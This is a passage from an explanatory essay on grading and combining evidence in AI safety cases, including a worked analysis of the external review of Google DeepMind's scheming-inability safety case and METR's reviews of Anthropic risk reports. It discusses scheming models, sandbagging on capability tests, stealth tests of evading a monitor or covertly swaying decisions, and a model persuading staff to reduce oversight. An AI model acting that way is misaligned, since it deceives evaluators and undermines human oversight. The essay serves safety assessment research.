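There is also no rule for combining verbal grades. On ENFSI's scale, two independent pieces of weak evidence have a combined likelihood ratio of 4 to 100. Three have a ratio of 8 to 1,000, so the combined evidence could be weak, moderate or moderately strong. The best response is for reviewers to grade the whole body of evidence directly. If they need to combine separate grades, they should use the numerical ranges behind them.

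A more serious worry is bias. A developer can call its own evidence "strong", and nobody can prove the word wrong. Someone can also choose convenient likelihoods, but numbers make the choice easier to spot. ENFSI's remedy would work for words as well. Before examining anything, the scientist writes down the possible findings and how probable each would be under each account. If the results are already known, a colleague who hasn't seen them can do this instead. AI testers could decide before a test how they would grade the evidence from a failure and from a success. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case also recommend that team members make their assessments individually before discussing them, to avoid groupthink.

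Readers can misunderstand even a carefully chosen word. Kristy Martire and colleagues published an experiment in 2014 in which 404 people read a summary of a burglary trial with either weak or strong expert evidence. The expert gave the strength of the evidence as a number, in words, in a table or on a visual scale. Some readers took weak evidence of guilt as evidence of innocence. Readers who were given numbers were the least prone to this error, and their beliefs changed by amounts closest to what the expert intended. Researchers have not settled which format people understand best.

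ENFSI warns about the same error and suggests wording that names both accounts, such as saying the findings are "slightly more probable" if one is true than if the other is. The NIST slides describe readers who judge a grade by its position in the table, so the fourth of six grades seems weak to one person and strong to another. Other readers dismiss everything in the lower grades. Printing the whole scale in the report won't prevent these mistakes, but a sentence that compares the two likelihoods gives readers a better basis for judging the result.

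### What a verbal report should contain

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case present each judgement as a claim, a category and a sentence or two of reasoning. A full report also needs to describe the evidence, name the main rival explanations and state what would change the judgement. The reviewers ask developers to say what would change it, and ENFSI requires a caveat that new information about a case may change the conclusions. A report on the failed software project might read as follows.

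| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | This version of the model, working alone with a code editor, a terminal and web access, cannot complete multi-day software projects. |
| Evidence | It failed one project, in one attempt, with one prompt and one set of tools. |
| Main rivals | The prompt or tools were too weak. The model had too little computing effort or no memory between sessions. It was sandbagging. |
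| Category | Weak confirmation: a failure is somewhat more probable if the model lacks the ability than if it has it. |
| Reason | Most incapable models would fail, but so would many capable ones. Assessors put the share of capable models that would get a bad test at 5% to 60%, for a ratio of 5.6 to 1.5. |
| What would change it | A second failure, in a set-up known to bring out the ability in other models, would raise the category to moderate. A completed project in that set-up would change it to disconfirmation. |

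Both entries in the last row hold for either assessor. A second failure would bring their ratios to 43 and 11, both "moderate" on ENFSI's scale. A completed project would bring them to 0.32 and 0.08. A reader who thinks that 30% of capable models would get a bad test can use the report's figures to calculate a ratio of about 2.5 for the original failure.

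## When numbers can be defended

A likelihood is easiest to defend when it follows from a statistical model. Suppose an AI model attempts 30 software projects and fails them all, and suppose the attempts are independent, with the same chance of success p each time. The probability of 30 failures is then (1 − p)³⁰. That comes to 0.740 if the AI model succeeds 1% of the time and 0.0424 if it succeeds 10% of the time, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate is

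0.99³⁰ / 0.90³⁰ = 1.1³⁰ ≈ 17

Anyone who accepts the assumptions has to accept the 17, because nobody's opinion of the AI model enters the calculation.

The ratio depends on which rates the reviewer compares. The same failures favour a 1% rate over a 5% rate by a factor of only 3.4, and over a 20% rate by a factor of about 600. A single success would also lower the ratio sharply. Each failure multiplies the ratio of 1% over 10% by 1.1, but a success multiplies it by 0.1, so 29 failures and one success give a ratio of 1.6.

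A reviewer needs a prior over all possible rates to calculate the probability that the true rate is below some limit r. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally probable beforehand, this probability after 30 failures is 1 − (1 − r)³¹. That is 96% for a limit of 10% and 80% for a limit of 5%.

All these figures are about success on tasks like these in this set-up. They say nothing about proxy validity or transfer. Suppose the claim is about what the AI model can do in a good set-up, and a bad set-up makes every attempt fail. One assessor puts the chance of a bad set-up at 5% and another puts it at 60%, as in the dispute over the single failed project. Their ratios for 1% over 10% are

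(0.95 × 0.740 + 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.0424 + 0.05) ≈ 8.3

(0.40 × 0.740 + 0.60) / (0.40 × 0.0424 + 0.60) ≈ 1.5

The broader claim has brought opinion back into the calculation, and the assessors now disagree by a factor of more than five.

### Placing a model between known models

*Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Xiao, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses likelihoods from a statistical model to rank AI models. Its reference points, or anchors, are six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the reasoning model o1. The anchors divide the capability scale into seven intervals, and the method calculates the probability that a new model falls in each.

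The test began with 170 questions from seven existing benchmarks, which were cut to 50 and reworded to make memorised answers less useful. Each anchor model attempted each question ten times. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest overall success rate, 14%, and o1 had the highest, 82%. These rates define the scale, and the prior probability of each interval is proportional to its width.

The method estimates a new model's chance of answering a question correctly from the anchors on either side of the model. If one anchor gets the question right 30% of the time and the next gets it right 70% of the time, the estimate for a model between them is 50%. The method then multiplies the likelihoods for all the questions and applies Bayes' theorem to the seven intervals.

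With all 50 questions, DeepSeek-R1 ranked between o3-mini-high and o1, and four other open models also had clear placements. With 20, each model's most probable interval still had a probability of at least 65%. With ten or fewer, the intervals became hard to tell apart.

The method accounts for which questions a model got right. In one trial on 20 questions, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B both scored 65%, but the method distinguished between them. Xiao and colleagues conclude that it distinguishes between models better than plain accuracy does. However, they compared the methods' results with each other and not with an independent ranking, so some of the extra distinctions may be wrong.

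Readers can check the stated formulas, and the one for repeated trials has a flaw. Suppose the two anchors get a question right 10% and 90% of the time, and a new model gets it right in five of ten attempts. The probability of exactly five successes is 0.0015 for either anchor, so the formula, which averages the two figures, also gives 0.0015. But the method is supposed to allow for any success rate between those of the anchors, and if all rates from 10% to 90% are equally probable, the probability is about 0.11. The formula therefore counts heavily against an interval when the model is near the middle of it.

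Multiplying across questions also assumes conditional independence, which is doubtful because o1 did better than DeepSeek-R1 mainly on questions that required knowledge of the sciences, humanities and arts. If a model is weak in one of these subjects, the method will overstate the certainty of its ranking. The result is still useful for a narrow claim about how a model compares with the anchors on questions like these. It is much weaker evidence that the model can't do something the questions don't test.

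### Confidence that rests on judgement

Most claims in a safety case cannot be tested with 30 independent trials. One example is a claim that a company will take its AI system offline within a day if the system turns out to be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a probability inside a claim, such as "the model completes fewer than one project in ten", from a person's confidence that the claim is true. The 30 failed projects are evidence about that probability, but the person's confidence also depends on whether the argument is sound.

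Those doubts can matter more than the risk that the argument calculates. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two with the formula

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

where P is the confidence that the argument is right, R₁ is the risk if it is right and R₂ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose R₁ is one in a million, R₂ is one in a hundred and P is 95%. The overall risk is about one in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong.

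Barrett and colleagues compare P to the reliability of a weather forecaster. If it is sunny on 19 of every 20 days when the forecaster predicts sun, we can be 95% confident in the next forecast of sun. AI developers have published too few safety cases to have such a record, so someone has to estimate the confidence.

Barrett and colleagues tried using language models to make such estimates in their 2025 study of a safety case about cyberattacks. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which they told to play 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel answered each question in up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that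 gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

To validate the procedure, the researchers gave the panel 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions had appeared after the model's training data ended, and the answers were known by the time of the study. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, which means its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened, even though the humans could sometimes use more than six months of extra news.

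Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, though. If 30 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who said 30% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would tell us nothing about which ones to expect. The panel tended to avoid extreme probabilities. It may also have disagreed more on questions it got wrong, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.053).

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a step in the safety case if they stood. The panel gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of standing, and gave 19% to the eighth, the worry that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning. Across ten runs of the procedure, the standard deviation for each defeater was only 4 to 7 percentage points. The procedure is therefore fairly reproducible, but 50 copies of one model will share its blind spots, and these questions,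 unlike the Metaculus ones, have no known answers.

### Why seven components need 99.3% each

The next problem was combining the confidence in each part of the argument. Barrett and colleagues examined the claim that the developer would detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Three subclaims supported it: the developer would detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more days and take the system offline within another day.

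Each of the three subclaims depended on its evidence and on a side-claim about that evidence, for example that a shutdown drill was realistic. A further side-claim, that there would be no delay between the three steps, brought the total to seven components.

At the time, Bloomfield and Rushby's method had two rules for combining the confidence in each component. The product rule multiplies the confidences. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts (1 minus each confidence) and subtracts the total from 1. With assumed confidences of 60% to 90% in the components, the product rule gave 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. The doubts added up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gave zero.

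Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from an overall confidence of 95%. If all seven components have the same confidence p, the product rule requires p⁷ = 0.95 and the other rule requires 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p is about 99.3% under both. For 100 components, the product rule would require 99.95% each. They doubted that anyone could reach such confidence about how a company will behave under pressure, and concluded that the calculation is more useful for trying out changes than for finding a trustworthy total.

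They used it, for instance, to decide which defeater to investigate first. Refuting the doubt about detection would raise the total from 17% to 25%, while refuting a doubt about whether managers would follow the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 20%. The order is more reliable than the totals because it doesn't depend on the other components. Under the product rule, the first change multiplies the total by 0.85 / 0.60, or 1.42, and the second by 0.90 / 0.80, or 1.13, so two people who disagree about the other components can still agree on what to investigate first. Stephen Barrett, who led this study, also led the 2026 review of Google DeepMind's safety case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. That review gave its judgements in words.

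### Rules that depend on how the subclaims relate

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either rule for general use. They had found that the rules nearly always produce low confidence in the top claim and barely reflect how the argument works. They now choose a formula based on why the argument has several subclaims. The table applies the new and old formulas to three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

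| How the subclaims relate | Formula | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| They remove doubts about the same claim, independently of one another | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |
| One removes all the doubts that the others remove | The highest confidence | 0.90 |
| They cover separate parts of the problem, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Weighted average | 0.865 |
| Each builds on the ones before it | Product of conditional confidences (0.90, 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.76 |
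| All must hold, and they are independent | Product | 0.61 |
| All must hold, and their relation is unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45% depending on the formula, although the three confidences are the same. Someone who wants a high figure could get one by choosing a convenient formula, so the choice of formula needs as much justification as the confidences do.

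Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of the weighted average in which a system faces two hazards. The argument has one subclaim for the first hazard alone, one for the second alone, and one for everything else, including both together. The assessors attribute 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk to these parts, and their confidence in the subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The average is

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.905

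They are also 99% confident in the side-claim that the three parts don't overlap and leave nothing out. Multiplying by 0.99 gives 89.6%.

The new formulas don't raise confidence in the cyberattack argument. Detection, revision and shutdown happen in sequence, so Bloomfield and Rushby use the product of conditional confidences, which here equals the old product. They get 21.8%, but they leave out the side-claim that there is no delay between steps. Including it at the assumed 80% brings the figure back to 17%.

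The 17% figure is the confidence that every step meets its own deadline. If detection took two days and revision took only three, the developer could still shut the system down within seven days, so 17% is better read as a lower limit on confidence in the main claim. A better model would estimate how long each step takes and add up the times.

### The dispute over quantification

The best-known criticism of such methods comes from Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who examined twelve of them in a 2016 report for NASA. They changed the methods' published examples slightly and often got implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of these results and argue that their own method avoids them.

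Averaging confidence across an argument's subclaims can hide a serious weakness. If 19 of 20 subclaims have 95% confidence and one has 5%, the average is still 90.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply to this kind of example that they calculate confidence only after reviewers have accepted every step as sound, and no reviewer would accept a subclaim at 5%. The reply works for such an extreme case, but a reviewer might well accept a subclaim at 60%, and the average would then be about 93%. Reporting the lowest confidence alongside the average would be safer.

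Another example starts with two equally weighted subclaims, held with 95% and 50% confidence, which average 72.5%. Splitting the 95% subclaim into ten smaller ones, each also at 95%, raises the average of all eleven to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived and say that confidence in the smaller subclaims would be lower. A simpler answer is to keep the weights fixed, so that the ten pieces together still count for half of the risk and the average stays at 72.5%.

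A third example is a method based on Bayesian networks. When confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by the confidence that the list is complete, so their figure would fall from 89.9% to 0.009%, which is far more sensible.

Avoiding known counterexamples doesn't prove that a method is accurate. Graydon and Holloway called for further validation before anyone relies on these methods for critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby's report doesn't compare their confidence figures with how systems later performed, so it doesn't provide that validation.

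In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) object to the numbers themselves, because a number doesn't show how anyone arrived at it. A confidence of 0.8 might come from years of data or from a guess, and the calculation treats both the same way. They propose marking each claim true, false or uncertain, and using "true" or "false" only when the supporting knowledge is strong.

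In an example from Hafver and colleagues, a developer claims that software finds cracks in photographs as well as human inspectors do on site. The inspectors might find more cracks in person than in photographs, and under the paper's rule the main claim is uncertain until someone resolves that doubt. Calling the claim uncertain is honest, but it doesn't show which of several doubts matters most. Hafver and colleagues explain how to find out by turning the rule into probabilities, but they warn against doing so because the result would look more precise than the knowledge behind it. Most AI safety cases would probably come out as "uncertain" under the rule, and the people in charge of a deployment would still have to choose what to investigate first.

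Historical failures provide examples both for and against using numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, US officials had different interpretations of the plan's "fair chance" of success. Bloomfield and Rushby, who take the example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, say this contributed to the failure. A percentage would have exposed the disagreement. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers were seriously worried that the rubber seals in its boosters would not work in the cold. Managers relied on numerical risk estimates that did not properly reflect this uncertainty. Listening to the engineers, or using a range that reflected their doubts, might have helped.

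### What practitioners do

Practitioners who write safety cases seldom use these calculations. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners from industries such as carmaking, aviation and defence. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent experts, 12 looked for defeaters, and nine used checklists. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system.

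Thirteen participants in the study by Diemert and colleagues had a negative opinion of quantitative methods. Some doubted that the results were trustworthy, and some said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". One expected trouble explaining to a regulator where a figure such as 86% had come from. But none of the 13 was known to have used such a method on a real system. Of the two participants who had, one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear. The researchers also recruited through their own professional contacts, so the figures may not represent the whole field.

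The only person in the group known to support using numbers had found that experts could correct a proposed probability more easily than produce one from nothing. The same person reported that looking for defeaters, which doesn't require numbers, had exposed about 25 problems that the company's earlier safety cases had missed.

The extra work is another obstacle. Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* that applying three quantitative methods to an argument with about 350 parts, close to the average size of six published cases, would take 13 to 26 hours. They assumed five minutes to judge each piece of evidence. Those judgements account for 11 of the 14 hours needed for the method based on Bayesian networks. Working out why a capable AI model might have failed a test would take much longer than five minutes.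 If each of the 132 pieces of evidence took an hour, the Bayesian method would take about 135 hours.

### Conditions for a useful number

A number can inform a decision if its author specifies the model behind it, states a range for every input that rests on judgement, checks which inputs would change the conclusion, and limits the claim to what the model covers. A report on the 30 failed projects could meet these conditions by saying:

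"The AI model failed all 30 projects drawn from this set, with these tools and this time limit. If the attempts were independent, this result is 17 times as probable at a 1% success rate as at a 10% rate. If those rates instead describe success in a good set-up, the ratio falls to between 1.5 and 8.3, because our assessors put the chance that this set-up blocked the ability at 5% to 60%. We have not estimated a ratio for deployed systems."

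Suppose the company has decided it needs a ratio of at least 5 for the claim about a good set-up. The same formula gives that ratio only if the chance of a bad set-up is below about 12%, and 12% lies within the assessors' range. The company therefore shouldn't rely on the result yet. It should next run the projects, in the same set-up, with another AI model known to be able to complete them. If that model also fails, the set-up is probably at fault, and the 17 is weak evidence of what the first model can do.

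## A worked case: the external review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, citing the model's results on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

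Six people carried out the review that became *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, for a total of about four person-months. The team had experience in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and evaluations, but some members had never worked on a safety case. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents.

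The reviewers began by studying Assurance 2.0, then read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts. Next they examined its scope and logic, modelled the system it covered, and worked out how that system could cause harm. Two of them weighed the test results only after this, alongside work on the theory behind the argument. Finally, the reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

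### The six judgements

The two team members graded three claims about each ability, using the five categories from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation".

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks represent the ability (proxy validity) | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| The model does badly on the tasks (performance) | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
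| The model lacks the ability (final inability claim) | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the evidence. One required the model to cover up an action from start to finish, and the other to get past an active monitor. The reviewers would have expected a model with top human-level stealth to do materially better on both. They found the cover-up test especially valuable because it combined several covert skills in one task.

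A third test, which involved long-term strategy, provided weaker evidence about stealth because a model that was bad at planning or managing risk would also fail it. The other two tests, one on patterns of oversight and one on influence over a person's decisions, provided almost no evidence about stealth.

No situational awareness test stood out in the same way, since nine of the eleven were variations on one task. The reviewers still considered the model's failures useful evidence that it does not reliably discover and remove hidden constraints in tasks like these. But a model could also fail these tests because it gave up too soon or used its tools badly.

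### Why support weakened as the claim moved towards real use

The reviewers divided a deployed system into eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. Google DeepMind's tests mainly examined one of them, the language model. In a real deployment, the prompt or a retrieved document might give the model facts about its situation that it could not have worked out for itself. The model could also accumulate such facts over many sessions, whereas most of the tests lasted only one. The surrounding software could combine steps that look harmless individually, so the model would need less stealth.

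As in the software example, broadening the claim to deployed systems also broadens the counterclaim, which now includes systems built on a model that would fail all eleven tests. The reviewers judged the failures "only moderately more expected" if the narrow claim about the tasks were true than if rival explanations were, and "only slightly more expected" if the claim about deployment were true.

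A deployed system's safeguards could also make it harder to cause harm, but Google DeepMind had not described its monitors, access controls or human review in enough detail for the reviewers to assess how much protection they would add.

### The missing half of the comparison

All six written explanations start with what the reviewers would expect if the claim were true, which is half of the comparison the method requires. Only the two about the final inability claims also mention other ways to get the same result, such as a narrow set of tasks or help from the rest of the deployed system. The reviewers' longer discussion fills some of the gaps in the other four.

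For performance on stealth, the reviewers do explain that a very stealthy model should have done better on the two strongest tests. However, the claim they graded was that the model did worse than people. Google DeepMind had acknowledged that its human baselines were few and noisy. If people complete a task half the time, there is a one in eight chance that all three people in a baseline will complete it. A model that also completes the task half the time would then look worse than people. The reviewers listed this weakness elsewhere but left it out of their explanation of the grade.

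For situational awareness, the reviewers compared the narrow claim, that the model does not display the behaviour these tests measure, with the possibility that the model was bad at using tools. But the narrow claim is still true if poor tool use is why the model fails. Poor tool use is a rival explanation only for the broad claim that the model lacks situational awareness, because a model could have that awareness and still fail. Bad luck, a poor prompt or sandbagging could make the narrow claim false, so the grade of "moderate" needed a different justification.

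The two grades for proxy validity are the hardest to defend. They rest on the content of the suite rather than the model's results. The reviewers wrote that a suite that represents real-world stealth should include concealment and evasion, and that parts of this one do. Suppose a representative suite would include such tasks with probability 0.95. An unrepresentative suite might include them with probability 0.70, because any competent team testing stealth would probably add some. With these invented figures, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.4. Evidence that scores on the suite predict covert behaviour in realistic deployments would be much stronger, because an unrepresentative suite would be unlikely to produce it.

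Google DeepMind had named three components of situational awareness: knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts to accomplish tasks, and seeking new information. The reviewers would have expected a good suite to test all three, but this one mainly tested the second. Such a gap is more likely in a poor suite than in a good one, so by this reasoning the evidence counts against proxy validity and should not have been rated as even "weak confirmation".

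The reviewers did not consider one reply to the objection about narrow coverage. If situational awareness requires all three components, a model that lacks any one of them lacks situational awareness, so a sound test of one component is enough for an inability claim. Narrow coverage would be a bigger problem for a claim that the model has situational awareness. The objection about persistence and tool use is more serious, because it casts doubt on whether the tasks soundly test even one component.

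### Sandbagging left out of the weighing

The two team members' explanations do not mention sandbagging, even though it is one of the main ways a capable model could fail. The team raised it separately in the first counter-case, arguing that even a moderately strategic model would have both the ability and a reason to hide its awareness from tests meant to find it.

The safety case is supposed to hold even if the model is misaligned, so the relevant P(E | not-C) is the chance that a misaligned model with the ability would fail the tests. Such a model is more likely to sandbag than a typical capable model. Suppose 2% of all capable models would deliberately fail every test, but 25% of misaligned capable models would. The likelihood ratio for the whole suite could then be at most 50 for capable models in general and at most 4 for misaligned ones.

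The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But a reviewer who accepted the 25% could not have given either final claim strong support, even if both suites had been excellent in every other way. A better use of the first counter-case would have been to include sandbagging in the weighing and report how the grades changed.

### Two tests with two verdicts

The reviewers assessed the stealth tests twice and reached different conclusions about two of them, the tests on oversight patterns and on influencing decisions. In the appendix on weighing evidence, they wrote that the results of these two tests were "not much more expected" if the model lacked top human-level stealth than under several rival explanations, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1 or slightly above. In the first counter-case, they wrote that the same tests provide weak evidence against Google DeepMind's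 claim, which implies a ratio below 1.

The difference could change the grade if the scale has a boundary at 10. Suppose the two strongest tests have ratios of 3 each, the strategy test has a ratio of 1.2, and all five tests are independent. If the two disputed tests have ratios of 1.1 each, the combined ratio is about 13. If they have ratios of 0.8 each, it is about 6.9.

One figure supports the harsher verdict. In the second counter-case, on human oversight, the reviewers reported that current models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time in the influence test. If that counts as a success, a stealthy model is more likely to produce it than one without stealth, so it is evidence against inability.

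The rival explanations in the appendix do not change this. They include the model's persuasiveness and time pressure on the person, either of which could help a model without stealth succeed. They make success more likely if the inability claim is true, which brings the ratio closer to 1, but they are no reason to think it is above 1.

However, Google DeepMind claimed only that the model lacked *top human-level* stealth. If highly skilled people could sway decisions 90% of the time, the model's rate of 35% to 56% would support the claim. The reviewers do not give a rate for people, so neither verdict is well supported. Roughly estimating the two likelihoods for each test would probably have exposed the contradiction before publication, because their ratio cannot be both above and below 1.

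### Why the outputs were "not directly useful"

The two people who weighed the evidence valued the structured examination more than its outputs, and the reviewers concluded that the exercise is worth trying if there is time. Their disappointment with the outputs is credible because Robin Bloomfield, one of the method's two creators, co-authored the paper. The reviewers did not say why the outputs were so little use, but the rest of the review suggests several reasons.

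The most likely explanation is that other flaws had already settled the verdict. The team saw after the first independent reading that the safety case was incomplete. They later wrote that, with closer contact, they could have quickly rejected it on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing information. By the time two members weighed the test results, no grade could have made the safety case acceptable.

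One of these flaws was in the theory that severe harm requires top human-level stealth. The reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a counterexample. A faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Nobody had hidden anything, but the update went out through a privileged channel and ordinary checks failed to stop it.

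The reviewers also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying faulty code. That loss is below their $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it is a weaker counterexample. Both cases were also accidents, but if a harmful change can pass ordinary checks by mistake, a model might get a similar change through on purpose without exceptional stealth. In that case, even strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked such stealth would not have shown that it was safe.

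The argument's logic had another flaw. Google DeepMind held that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, so its case needed to show only that the model lacked one of them. The reviewers objected that a stealthy model without situational awareness could get the information it needs from its prompt, and that a model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to reduce oversight. They recommended that the case show the model lacks both abilities.

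Suppose a decision-maker is 70% sure that the model lacks stealth and 70% sure that it lacks situational awareness, and treats these as independent. The confidence that it lacks at least one is 1 − 0.30 × 0.30, or 91%. The confidence that it lacks both is 0.70 × 0.70, or 49%. If better tests raised each figure from 70% to 80%, the confidence that it lacks both would rise only to 64%, so the choice between "at least one" and "both" matters more here than a considerable improvement in the evidence.

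Google DeepMind had also set no target for how low the risk needed to be, and the reviewers noted that without one it was impossible to say how good the evidence had to be. It was unclear whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. A grade such as "weak confirmation" is more useful when someone has decided in advance that a particular release requires at least "moderate".

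Finally, the grades contained little information. Three of the six were "moderate" and three were "weak", and the paper's list of nine main gaps in the safety case includes only one line on the weak evidence. The actionable details, such as the overlap between tests, reappear in the first counter-case, where they support a direct objection. The weighing may therefore have helped indirectly, by giving the team material for its counter-cases. This safety case had many other problems, so one review of it can't show how useful the grades would be for a sound case.

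### METR's best guess

The counter-cases are meant to show only that the safety case had not ruled out severe harm from Gemini 2.5 Pro, not that the model would cause it. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR addressed risk itself for a different developer, Anthropic. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

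The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

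Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the conclusions did not change during its checks. Anthropic allowed this criticism to be published, but a veto can still make published reviews less informative because readers never see the ones a developer blocks.

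Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its claims as verbal probabilities rather than degrees of support. Its first main claim, that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", is an inability claim much like Google DeepMind's claim about stealth. Since METR's agreement depends mainly on the models' limited capabilities, the questions about proxy validity, performance and transfer also apply to METR's best guess.

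The wording also makes it hard to see how the evidence combines. Anthropic concludes that severe, hidden misalignment present in all contexts is "very unlikely". Its four arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of these particular models, and an assessment of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they may justify the stronger conclusion, but only if they don't all depend on the same assumption, such as that the models behave in tests as they do elsewhere.

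An assessor can report both the strength of the evidence and an overall judgement, as METR (2026) did in an earlier review. In May 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the risk, partly because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

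METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In terms of confirmation theory, Anthropic's evidence added little support, but the claim was still probable given everything METR knew.

### What a decision-maker can do with each

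Grades for separate claims are most useful to whoever has to improve the evidence. Google DeepMind could see from the review of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it needed to test the whole deployed system and add tests of situational awareness that involve memory and several sessions. Someone with a different prior could also use the grades to update it, at least roughly. But an executive can't tell from a grade of "weak confirmation" whether the model is safe enough to deploy, because a weakly supported claim can still be very probable.

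An executive can act on a best guess immediately, and the reasons behind it show when it will need to be replaced. METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, so a much more capable model would need a new assessment even if every safeguard stayed the same. The executive can't easily separate the evidence from METR's starting assumptions, though. A reader who was more worried to begin with can't work out how much the October review should change their mind.

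Reporting only a single best guess can also leave out a warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company told only that the risk was low might change nothing, but if it also knew about the threshold, it could start stronger precautions before the risk rose.
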